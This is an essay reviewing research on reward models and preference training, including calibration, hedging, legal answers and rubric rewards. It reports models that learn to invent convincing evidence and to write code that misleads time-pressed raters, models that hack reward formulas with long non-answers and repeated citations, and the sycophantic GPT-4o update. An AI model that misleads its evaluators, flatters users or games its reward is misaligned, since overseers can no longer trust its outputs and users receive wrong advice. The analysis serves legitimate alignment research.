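Results on school maths show that a model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time. When Llama 3 8B worked step by step, PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut its calibration error from 43.7 to 25.7 points. Those figures are consistent with an average stated confidence of roughly 99% both before and after. Calibration improved because the model got more answers right, but its confidence scores still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.51 before PPO and 0.52 after.

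### Do newer reward models and judges behave the same way?

They do for hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues used and several near the top of a current leaderboard. The test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of right and wrong answers to questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

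They also say a good reward model should rank the plain right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer. Preferring plain wording is reasonable when the answer is right, since a hedge makes a correct answer less useful. But all five reward models also preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when only the right answer was hedged. The test included no boosters, so it doesn't show whether newer reward models still prefer plain statements to boosted ones.

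Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness, but not hedges, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the choices of people, four reward models and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

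The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, and they ranked the vague answer higher much more often than people did. The judge models also favoured vague answers more than people did. People and reward models both strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed in only about 15% of cases. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These results support the suspicion that reward models exaggerate surface patterns in their training data.

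Vagueness and hedging both make an answer harder to prove wrong, but vagueness doesn't express doubt. "Courts consider a range of factors when deciding whether a contract exists" is true and sounds confident, but it is useless to the buyer. If a reward model penalises hedges and favours vagueness, training a model with it could plausibly produce more sentences like that one. Neither of the two newer studies trained a model to test this, and the comparison with judge models didn't include hedges.

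### Attempts to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they trained the reward model further on answers with random confidence figures, so that it would prefer a high figure on an answer raters had chosen and a low figure on one they had rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

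Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence figure removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains a further point if the model claims full confidence and loses a point if it claims none. An answer one point below average loses a further point if the model claims full confidence and gains a point if it claims none.

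On commonsense questions answered directly, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 17.3 points after ordinary PPO. The first correction reduced it to 12.1 and the second to 4.6, with accuracy close to 77% throughout. However, the AUC was 0.58 under both ordinary PPO and the second correction. The model's confidence had fallen without becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones, much like the change from model A to model B in the invented example.

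A version of the first correction adapted for DPO did better. On school maths with step-by-step working, it cut Mistral 7B's calibration error from 41.8 to 18.9 points and raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.72. Further DPO on the same pairs without the new confidence objective cut the error only to 34.6 points and raised the AUC only to 0.60, so the objective contributed to the improvement.

Neither correction uses the true answers. An answer counts as good if raters chose it or the reward model gave it a high score. If the polished contract answer with the wrong rule gets the higher reward, the correction trains the model to be confident about that rule.

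Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual training pairs by rewriting rejected answers to be vaguer or wordier, then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one. The model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They call this disagreement "miscalibration", which is unrelated to calibration as used in the table above. Because the measure compares the model with human choices, a lower figure can't show that the model has lost a bias the human raters share.

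Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The penalty on hedges shrank in all five reward models. The models now scored plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first when no answers were hedged, and hedged wording higher on questions they had got wrong. This is close to the desired behavior, and the models' accuracy on a general benchmark didn't drop significantly.

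Some rewards can encourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models in which a model could exploit the judge by hedging systematically. To prevent this, the method penalizes hedges beyond an allowance that depends on the caption's length. One extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.90, and five multiply it by about 0.61. The penalty is the same whether or not the image is unclear.

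### When a hedge is part of the legal answer

Hedges in legal answers often reflect uncertainty in the law or the facts rather than the adviser's own doubt. If two appeal courts have decided the same point in opposite ways and no higher court has settled it, "it is arguable" is a correct description of the law, and a plain "yes" is an error. Similarly, an adviser who hasn't seen the seller's letter has to include the warning about actual notice. Both hedges are substance, because removing them changes what the client should believe or do next.

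A legal writer can usually cut "every case depends on its facts" without losing anything. The same is true of "this is not legal advice", which may affect the writer's liability but doesn't change the answer to the client's question. Those phrases are matters of form, but a hedge can also misstate the law. For example, "it is arguable that a posted acceptance takes effect on posting" presents a settled rule as an open question.

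Word lists can't make these distinctions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "may", "likely" and "unclear" as hedges and "clearly" and "certainly" as boosters, which is sensible for the moral explanations it analyses. But in a legal memo, "the court may award costs" states with certainty that the court has that power, and "clearly" can be part of the legal test a court must apply.

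None of these studies separates hedges of substance, such as "the authorities are divided", from hedges of form, such as "I'm not entirely sure". Zhou and colleagues found hedges by matching word patterns, and their reward test used capital cities, on which authorities don't disagree. Leng and colleagues assigned confidence figures at random. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, tone and content changed together. Fein and colleagues came closest, since they could tell whether a hedge was attached to a right or a wrong answer, but their prefix only expressed doubt about the speaker's own knowledge. It would be risky to assume that reward models treat the two kinds of hedge in the same way.

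A direct test would need pairs of legal answers that are identical except for one hedge. For half of the questions, the law would be settled and the facts complete. For the other half, lawyers would have confirmed that the courts disagree or that a decisive fact is missing. A reward model that scores answers on their substance should give the unhedged answer a higher score in the first half and the hedged answer a higher score in the second.

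## The disputed experiment on whether human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors when a prompt told the model to write authoritatively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report that preference training has the same effect without such a prompt. After training, their models were not right more often, but raters working under a time limit approved more of their answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that, in one of the two tasks, the models had been trained without most of the text needed to answer the questions.

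### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers they could check but a hurried rater would find hard to judge. The first was reading comprehension, in which the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argue for its choice. The second was programming, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

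The experiment used a 7B Llama 2 model for reading and a DeepSeek coding model of the same size for programming. Both models were first trained to imitate example answers and then trained with PPO.

For the reading task, the experiment used two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. The general model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter their own prompts and compare two models' answers.

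The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters checked programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

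In the final evaluation, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about a passage. They could consult the passage but had three minutes per answer, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary speed. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task, didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had removed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who just agreed with the model.

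### More approval without more correct answers

In the table, rater error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The last column is the share of wrong answers that raters called right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
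| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs. Raters were wrong more than 50% of the time on answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward, which is worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Combined with the changes in approval and rater error, this implies that wrong answers that raters approved rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers, while right answers that they approved rose by 0.1 points. Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers.

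Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the run, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

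### How wrong answers convinced raters

The reading model had invented evidence before PPO, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. After training, its invented evidence fitted its argument. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with a long quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also argued more consistently. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

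These changes go beyond polish, because an invented statistic is a claim and so worsens the substance of an answer. The training had made the answers look better reasoned. Raters find this appearance harder to discount than headings or a confident tone, because a careful rater is supposed to look for evidence and consistency.

The programs became less polished. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had trouble following them and relied on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but the rater found its error because the code was clearly laid out. The reward depended only on whether programs passed two easy tests, so training did not encourage readable code.

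Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance here. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats this kind of result as a failure to transfer between tasks, so the model may still have an internal signal that its answer is wrong.

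### Training on correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained both models again, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the coding model only for passing all the tests. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

This time correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. Raters became more likely to approve wrong answers, but the increase was much smaller than in the main experiment. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward didn't encourage good ones, and raters often said they were unsure. On programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

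The control suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same kind of training gave different results with a better reward. But rewarding true correctness requires a known answer to every question, which a developer training a model to write legal advice seldom has. The reading control also shows a drawback of rewarding only the final answer, because a lawyer needs sound reasons as well as the right conclusion.

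### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the experiment, and started by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. The reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. Even the starting checkpoint in the published code, a copy saved before PPO, chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the original researchers hadn't known.

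They found in the code that the training program cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the answers, and it classified 86% to 88% as insufficient. This is a model's estimate, and the prompt required the answer to follow "unambiguously", so some of those stories may still have contained useful clues. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was at least competent at the task.

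During PPO, both reward models scored each argument based on the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on human verdicts without the accompanying stories. Neither model could check whether a quotation was real, so an invented quotation that supported the argument could receive as high a score as a genuine one.

Readers of the paper would have had trouble noticing this. An appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the opening of each story.

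The original reading result now looks much like case (b) in the invented example of sound and polished answers, where soundness adds nothing to the reward and stays at 50%. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original model's accuracy on two-option questions fell from about 52% to about 50%. The model was practically guessing from the start, so there was little correct reasoning for training to preserve or damage.

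The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In the version of the re-examination posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, its authors write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, so the evidence that raters approved more wrong programs after training remains largely intact.

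### What happened with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original experiment had it choose first and then justify its choice. The new prompts told the reward model to score correctness and described a check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story.

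| Run | Model and prompting | Story text | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 7B, answer first | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | about 52% → 50% |
| Re-run | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |
| Re-run with the text removed again | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | ended close to chance |

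With the full text, accuracy rose along with the reward. The general reward model was trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who weren't grading reading comprehension. The result is therefore strong evidence that a reward model trained on ordinary preferences can improve the substance of answers when it can check that substance.

The third run shows how much the text mattered, since accuracy stayed near chance without it. But the run also undermines Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the reward hacking they saw was "entirely due to" the missing text. They define reward hacking here as the reward going up while accuracy goes down, and that no longer happened in the third run, even though the text was still missing. The new model or the new prompting must therefore have contributed. They did not test these two changes separately, partly because each run took eight graphics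 processors about three days.

Their definition also leaves out part of Wen and colleagues' claim. The original claim was that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, which doesn't require correctness to fall. If the reward rose in the third run while accuracy stayed near chance, the model might still have become more convincing to people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody can tell whether it did.

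The same gap affects the successful run. The model is still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors could be more convincing than before. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that got past the raters would fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%. A developer would probably accept errors that are harder to detect if fewer went undetected overall, but a client who received one might not.

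### The authors' reply

The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original authors. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to study the effects of flawed supervision. They didn't prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They also argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still do it. On the missing stories, they say real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long source.

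The last argument is the best one. A rater with three minutes and a 5,000-token story is in some ways like a reward model that can't see the story, and the original human study shows how badly such raters can do. But a rater can still search the story for a suspicious quotation, so a reward model without the story could reward fabrications that a moderately careful rater would have caught.

The argument about common practice is weaker. Training software may well cut long inputs by default, but a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would have a strong reason to notice that the model was receiving only a tenth of each one. The letter bias in the starting checkpoint was another sign that something was wrong before preference training began.

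The reply also describes the experiment differently from the paper. In the paper, Wen and colleagues say they studied a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrast their work with experiments that use rewards designed to be hacked. In the reply, they call it a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. An experiment of that kind supports a narrower claim, that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing when the supervision lacks essential information. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

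On the reading task, Chandna and colleagues are right that the original setup was a poor test of standard RLHF. But they haven't shown that the missing text was the only cause, or that raters can still catch errors as well as before after better-informed training. The programming result is better evidence for the original claim, though the reward used there was a deliberately weak imitation of what raters do. The original paper remains influential, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) names it as the closest earlier result to its own work.

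### A production case from user feedback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports a related failure in a released product, an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good ratings in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has created incentives to mislead people in production, but distinguish it from training on the judgements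 of paid raters. The complaints about GPT-4o concerned flattery and validation, so the case is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of expert answers.

### When neither the model nor the rater has the documents

The conditions of the original reading experiment can easily arise in specialist work. Suppose the buyer in the contract example asks whether the seller's letter required actual notice of acceptance, but doesn't attach the letter. A sound answer would be that this depends on the letter's wording, with a request to see it. A worse answer would quote an invented clause and apply it correctly. If the rater hasn't seen the letter either, the second answer may well look more complete and useful. Training on many such choices would reward the model for inventing clauses, even though every rater wanted accurate advice.

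A lawyer acting as rater has knowledge that was unavailable to the reward models in the experiment. They might recognise that a quoted rule doesn't exist, or that a clause would be unusual in that kind of letter. But they can't work out from legal knowledge what this particular letter says. Similarly, if an answer cites a case that the rater doesn't know and doesn't open, the rater has only the case's name, a plausible quotation and a consistent argument to judge by. A model can produce all three even if the case doesn't support the answer's conclusion.

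Developers could avoid the worst of this by giving the model and the rater the same complete file, and by leaving out comparisons that nobody can judge without a missing document. Alternatively, they could keep those questions and explicitly reward answers that identify what is missing. The rater would still need time to use the file. The freelancers in the original study had the story available, but after the model was trained, they approved 65% to 70% of its wrong answers on questions it had also got wrong before training.

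Software can do some of the checking. A program that compares quotations with the source, like the check described in the re-run's prompts, would catch an invented clause but not a genuine one quoted without the exception in the next sentence. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model had also learned to use real passages selectively, and one rater accepted a wrong answer because the model had supported it with text from the story.

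## A legal model trained to sound like a lawyer

The reward models in the original reading experiment scored whole arguments, though they had no access to the story. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a legal model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with a reward formula that counts only citations, legal terms and words. The model's responses became longer and more lawyerly, but almost none of them contained an answer.

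The experiment wasn't preference training in the strict sense, because no lawyer or other rater compared responses. It shows what a reward for form alone can do, but not that lawyers' preferences reward only form. A lawyer who asked a yes-or-no question would be unlikely to prefer a response that said neither yes nor no.

### The formula and the training method

The reward for a response is

$$r=\tilde c+0.7\,\tilde l+0.3\,\tilde w$$

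where $\tilde c$, $\tilde l$ and $\tilde w$ stand for the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, with limits at −3 and 3. A response that is average in all three respects scores zero. The bare reply "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, whether or not yes is correct.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for reasoning models. The model writes a group of eight responses to each question, and the formula scores them. Each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, subject to a small KL penalty. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that comparing responses within a group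 removes the need for the extra network that PPO uses.

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain why length changed the most even though it has the smallest weight, 0.3. Citations and legal terms were rare at first. In a group of responses with neither, only length determines which ones gain, and the division cancels out its small weight.

### What happened to the answers

The questions came from LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. Sahoo and Shenk chose 16 tasks with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. They trained on 476 questions and tested on 320 others, 20 per task. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and counted any response without that line as wrong.

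| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The third row is very weak evidence that the model got better at law. Its percentages correspond to 160 right out of 288 answers before training and 23 out of 35 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the earlier figure.

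The 35 answers are also an uneven sample. Just over half came from two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a sentence overrules an earlier case, and the model had done better than average on both before training. At its earlier accuracy on each task, the model would have got about 59% of these questions right, so the apparent gain shrinks to two or three answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy among the answers given fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, though the model gave only five answers after training, one of them right. Sahoo and Shenk treat the higher accuracy on the 35 answers as weak evidence that the model kept its ability.

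The starting model had little ability to lose in any case, because its answers, when it gave any, were barely distinguishable from guesses. The setup may be partly responsible, since the researchers had turned off Qwen3's separate reasoning mode and kept responses short. Their starting model got 30% right on a LegalBench task about causality, while *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for the same model, though both papers report about 60% on judicial ethics. Because the experiment started near chance, it can't show whether a reward for form damages sound legal reasoning. It also used a single small model, one set of weights and one random seed.

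### Did the model avoid answering, or run out of room?

The answers seem to be missing because responses were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. The answer was supposed to come last, so a response that hit the limit usually ended before reaching it. In the training logs, the average length grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half, and it was exactly 256 at the end. The formula rewarded extra words up to about 308, more than the limit allowed.

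In an earlier abstract on the ICML website, Sahoo and Shenk called the collapse "strategic" and said the model had learned that long non-answers score higher than short correct answers. They kept "strategic abstention" in the revised paper's title, but they acknowledge in the paper that their results can't distinguish a learned preference for not answering from answers that the limit cut off.

Running the trained model again with a higher token limit would help to settle this. Nothing after the 256th token affected the reward, so training did not directly penalize answers that came later. If the answers reappeared, the limit would be the likely cause. Counting the unanswered responses that ended before the limit would also help, since nothing cut those off.

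### The proof that not answering is optimal

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof (Proposition 3.2) that never answering is optimal under any reward of this kind that doesn't penalize it. They call this the Saul Goodman equilibrium, after a television lawyer who is better at selling than at law.

The proof assumes that the model can write text of the same length, with the same number of citations and legal terms, whether or not it adds an answer line. The line then doesn't affect the reward, so a model that never answers scores at least as well as one that answers at the end of the same text. The model that never answers also scores better than one that sometimes replies only "Answer: Yes", because that reply is short and has no citations.

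This establishes less than the paper claims. Under the proof's assumption, a long response gets the same reward whether or not it ends with an answer, so both are optimal. The formula penalises only short responses. By the exponential formula for the trained policy, a model whose reward doesn't depend on whether it answers should keep answering as often as before, which here was 90% of the time.

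The length limit changes this, as Sahoo and Shenk note in a remark after the proof. The longest responses, unlike short ones, have no room for an answer, so rewarding length makes answers rarer even though the formula doesn't depend on whether a response contains one.

They suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below what fits within the limit. The cap alone might not be enough, because longer responses also leave more room for citations and legal terms. They also suggest adding a reward for correctness. With any positive weight, adding a right answer to the same text would raise the total reward. But the weight would have to be more than 2 for a bare right answer to compete with the long responses, which scored about 1 on average late in training.

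### Three diagnostics and a withdrawn figure

The paper proposes three measures to detect this kind of failure before a model is released. The Confidence Theater Score combines the same three counts into a number between 0 and 1 meant to show how lawyerly a response looks. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but it mostly measures length, since two extra words raise it more than one extra citation. One response with no citations or legal terms scored 0.988 because it was 203 words long.

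The Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of a response's citations that have a believable form, averaged over responses. A reference to a law report passes if the report series exists and the volume, page and year are within set ranges. A case name passes if each party's name has at least three letters. A response with no citations scores zero.

After training, the rate was 0.107. The earlier abstract interpreted this as 89.3% of the citations being structurally implausible, but the revised paper withdraws that interpretation. The measure came from the set of 84 responses, and it would also be 0.107 if nine responses contained citations, all plausible in form, and the other 75 contained none. All 12 case names that the software found passed the check.

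The cited cases may not all be real. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a corruption of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a US Supreme Court case. But "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a real case whose name the software shortened. Nobody has checked the names against a case database, so the share of invented citations is unknown.

The Regret Gap compares the formula's score with a correctness score:

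$$\text{Regret Gap}=\Delta r_{\text{formula}}-\alpha\,\Delta r_{\text{correct}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change since training began, and $\alpha$ is a conversion factor fitted on the first tenth of training. The gap ended at about 1.1. However, the correctness score gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. On the 320 test questions, the average score would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03 while the share of right answers fell from 50% to 7%. The gap therefore mostly reflects the rise in the formula's score. Counting the missing answers would have exposed the problem much sooner.

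### Rewards for real citations

Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that a database confirms. Hu and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-8B on Chinese law. They combined rewards for correct results with a reward for the share of statute citations that matched a real provision. That share rose from 54% to 93%, but the model's score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

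The model was repeating itself. Citations per response rose from 3.2 to 12.5, and the model mentioned each correct and relevant statute almost five times on average. A response that cites one real statute and one invented one scores 50%. Citing the real one nine times raises the score to 90%, even though the response still includes the invented one. When Hu and colleagues instead dropped the citation reward once it stopped helping and returned to the best saved copy of the model, the model averaged 4.3 citations per response and its statute score reached 0.681.

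A real citation can also fail to support the point it is cited for. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested systems for detecting false citations in legal briefs. The best system scored 68.8% on F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. Misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports 99.7% accuracy after DPO on pairs of verified and deliberately corrupted citations, but warns that surface form alone is largely enough to tell them apart.

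Accurate citations don't guarantee a good answer. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) gave a Thai model the retrieved law and rewarded it for citing the right sections. In some runs they also rewarded the answer itself, based either on how close its meaning was to a reference answer or on whether a judge model found that it covered and agreed with the reference. The table gives results on commercial law. "Coverage" is how much of the reference answer the response included, and "consistency" is how often the response didn't contradict the reference.

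| Reward | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Citations only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Citations and similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Citations and judge's verdict | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Rewarding citations alone improved the citations but made the answers slightly worse. Adding either answer reward improved all three measures, including the citations. The gains didn't carry over well to harder questions about tax rulings, where the similarity reward lowered coverage from 0.34 to 0.25.

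### Rewards for the right answer

When each question has a known answer, a developer can reward the result directly. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CLARity* with multiple-choice questions from China's judicial examination. A 7B Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of responses whose reasoning agreed with the final answer fell from 92.3% to 69.3%. In some responses, the model argued for one option and then selected another.

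The model still improved overall, since responses that were both right and consistent rose from 28.5% to 45.0%. Lin and colleagues then had a small general-purpose model penalise mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice, and recombined easy questions into harder ones. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 56.4%, but the share of responses that were both right and consistent rose to 54.4%. Consistent reasoning can still be wrong in law, although human evaluators also found the facts more accurate.

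In *LEGAL∆*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning on correct answers with DPO, using a 14B model on Chinese legal tasks. DPO raised the average score on the kinds of task used in training from 64.2 to 68.4, but lowered it on other legal tests from 81.0 to 77.8. Their own method raised the two averages to 72.2 and 82.9. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that grows with how much the written reasoning increases the model's confidence in that answer. They scored only the final answers, not the reasoning.

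A reward can also improve a model's conclusions while narrowing its analysis. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rubrics drawn from Korean judgments. The model reasoned more correctly but covered fewer of the issues the court had addressed. In legal advice, that could mean leaving out the warning about actual notice.

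### When declining to answer is right

Sahoo and Shenk also suggest penalising any response without a yes or no. That would suit their test, where every question had an answer, but it would work badly when a client hasn't supplied the seller's letter. Declining to answer can be part of the substance of legal advice, as can hedges that describe real uncertainty in the law.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to make this distinction. They took 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and paired each with passages that either included the supporting text or left it out. The preferred response answered and kept to the sources when the supporting text was there, and declined to answer when it was missing.

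The best training data raised a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by up to 25.6 points. Balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses helped substantially, because refusals tend to be short and a reward model can otherwise learn to judge by length. Some of the improvement carried over to American law, including a 16.2-point gain on questions about housing statutes. Franzone and colleagues tested only the reward models, so it is still unclear whether a model trained with one would decline to answer at the right times.

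## Medical and scientific answers trained against written checklists

Sahoo and Shenk's formula gave no extra reward for a right answer. A rubric can, because its criteria specify what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Lawyers also use rubrics to evaluate models, but most of the evidence on training with rubrics comes from medicine and science.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

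Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A verifier, meaning the judge model that applies the rubric, decides yes or no on each criterion. The reward is then

$$r=\frac{\sum_k |w_k|\,q_k}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 if the answer meets a desirable criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, this is the same reward that developers use for maths.

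*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction is risky.

The table shows scores for two invented answers. The short one gives the formula and the calculation, recommends 150 mEq, and explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first because overcorrection can cause harm. The long one gives the same formula, calculation and explanation, but recommends 500 mEq. It also repeats the patient's blood results and explains what they indicate.

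| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 2 | No | Yes |
| Fault: doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Avoided | Avoided |
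| Reward | | 18/23 = 0.78 | 18/23 = 0.78 |

The long answer recommends more than three times the right dose and still gets the same reward as the other answer. It makes up the five lost points by repeating and interpreting figures that were already in the question. The two answers also tie under the standard weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in their experiments for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls.

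In another version, the verifier reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10 instead of summing scores for each item. It can therefore let a wrong dose outweigh everything else.

### The case for rubrics

A rubric can supply knowledge that the judge model lacks. In the contract example, if a criterion requires the answer to treat a posted acceptance as effective on posting, the judge only has to check whether it does, and needs no prior knowledge of the postal rule. A developer can also read the criteria to see what the reward is for, which is hard to do with a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons.

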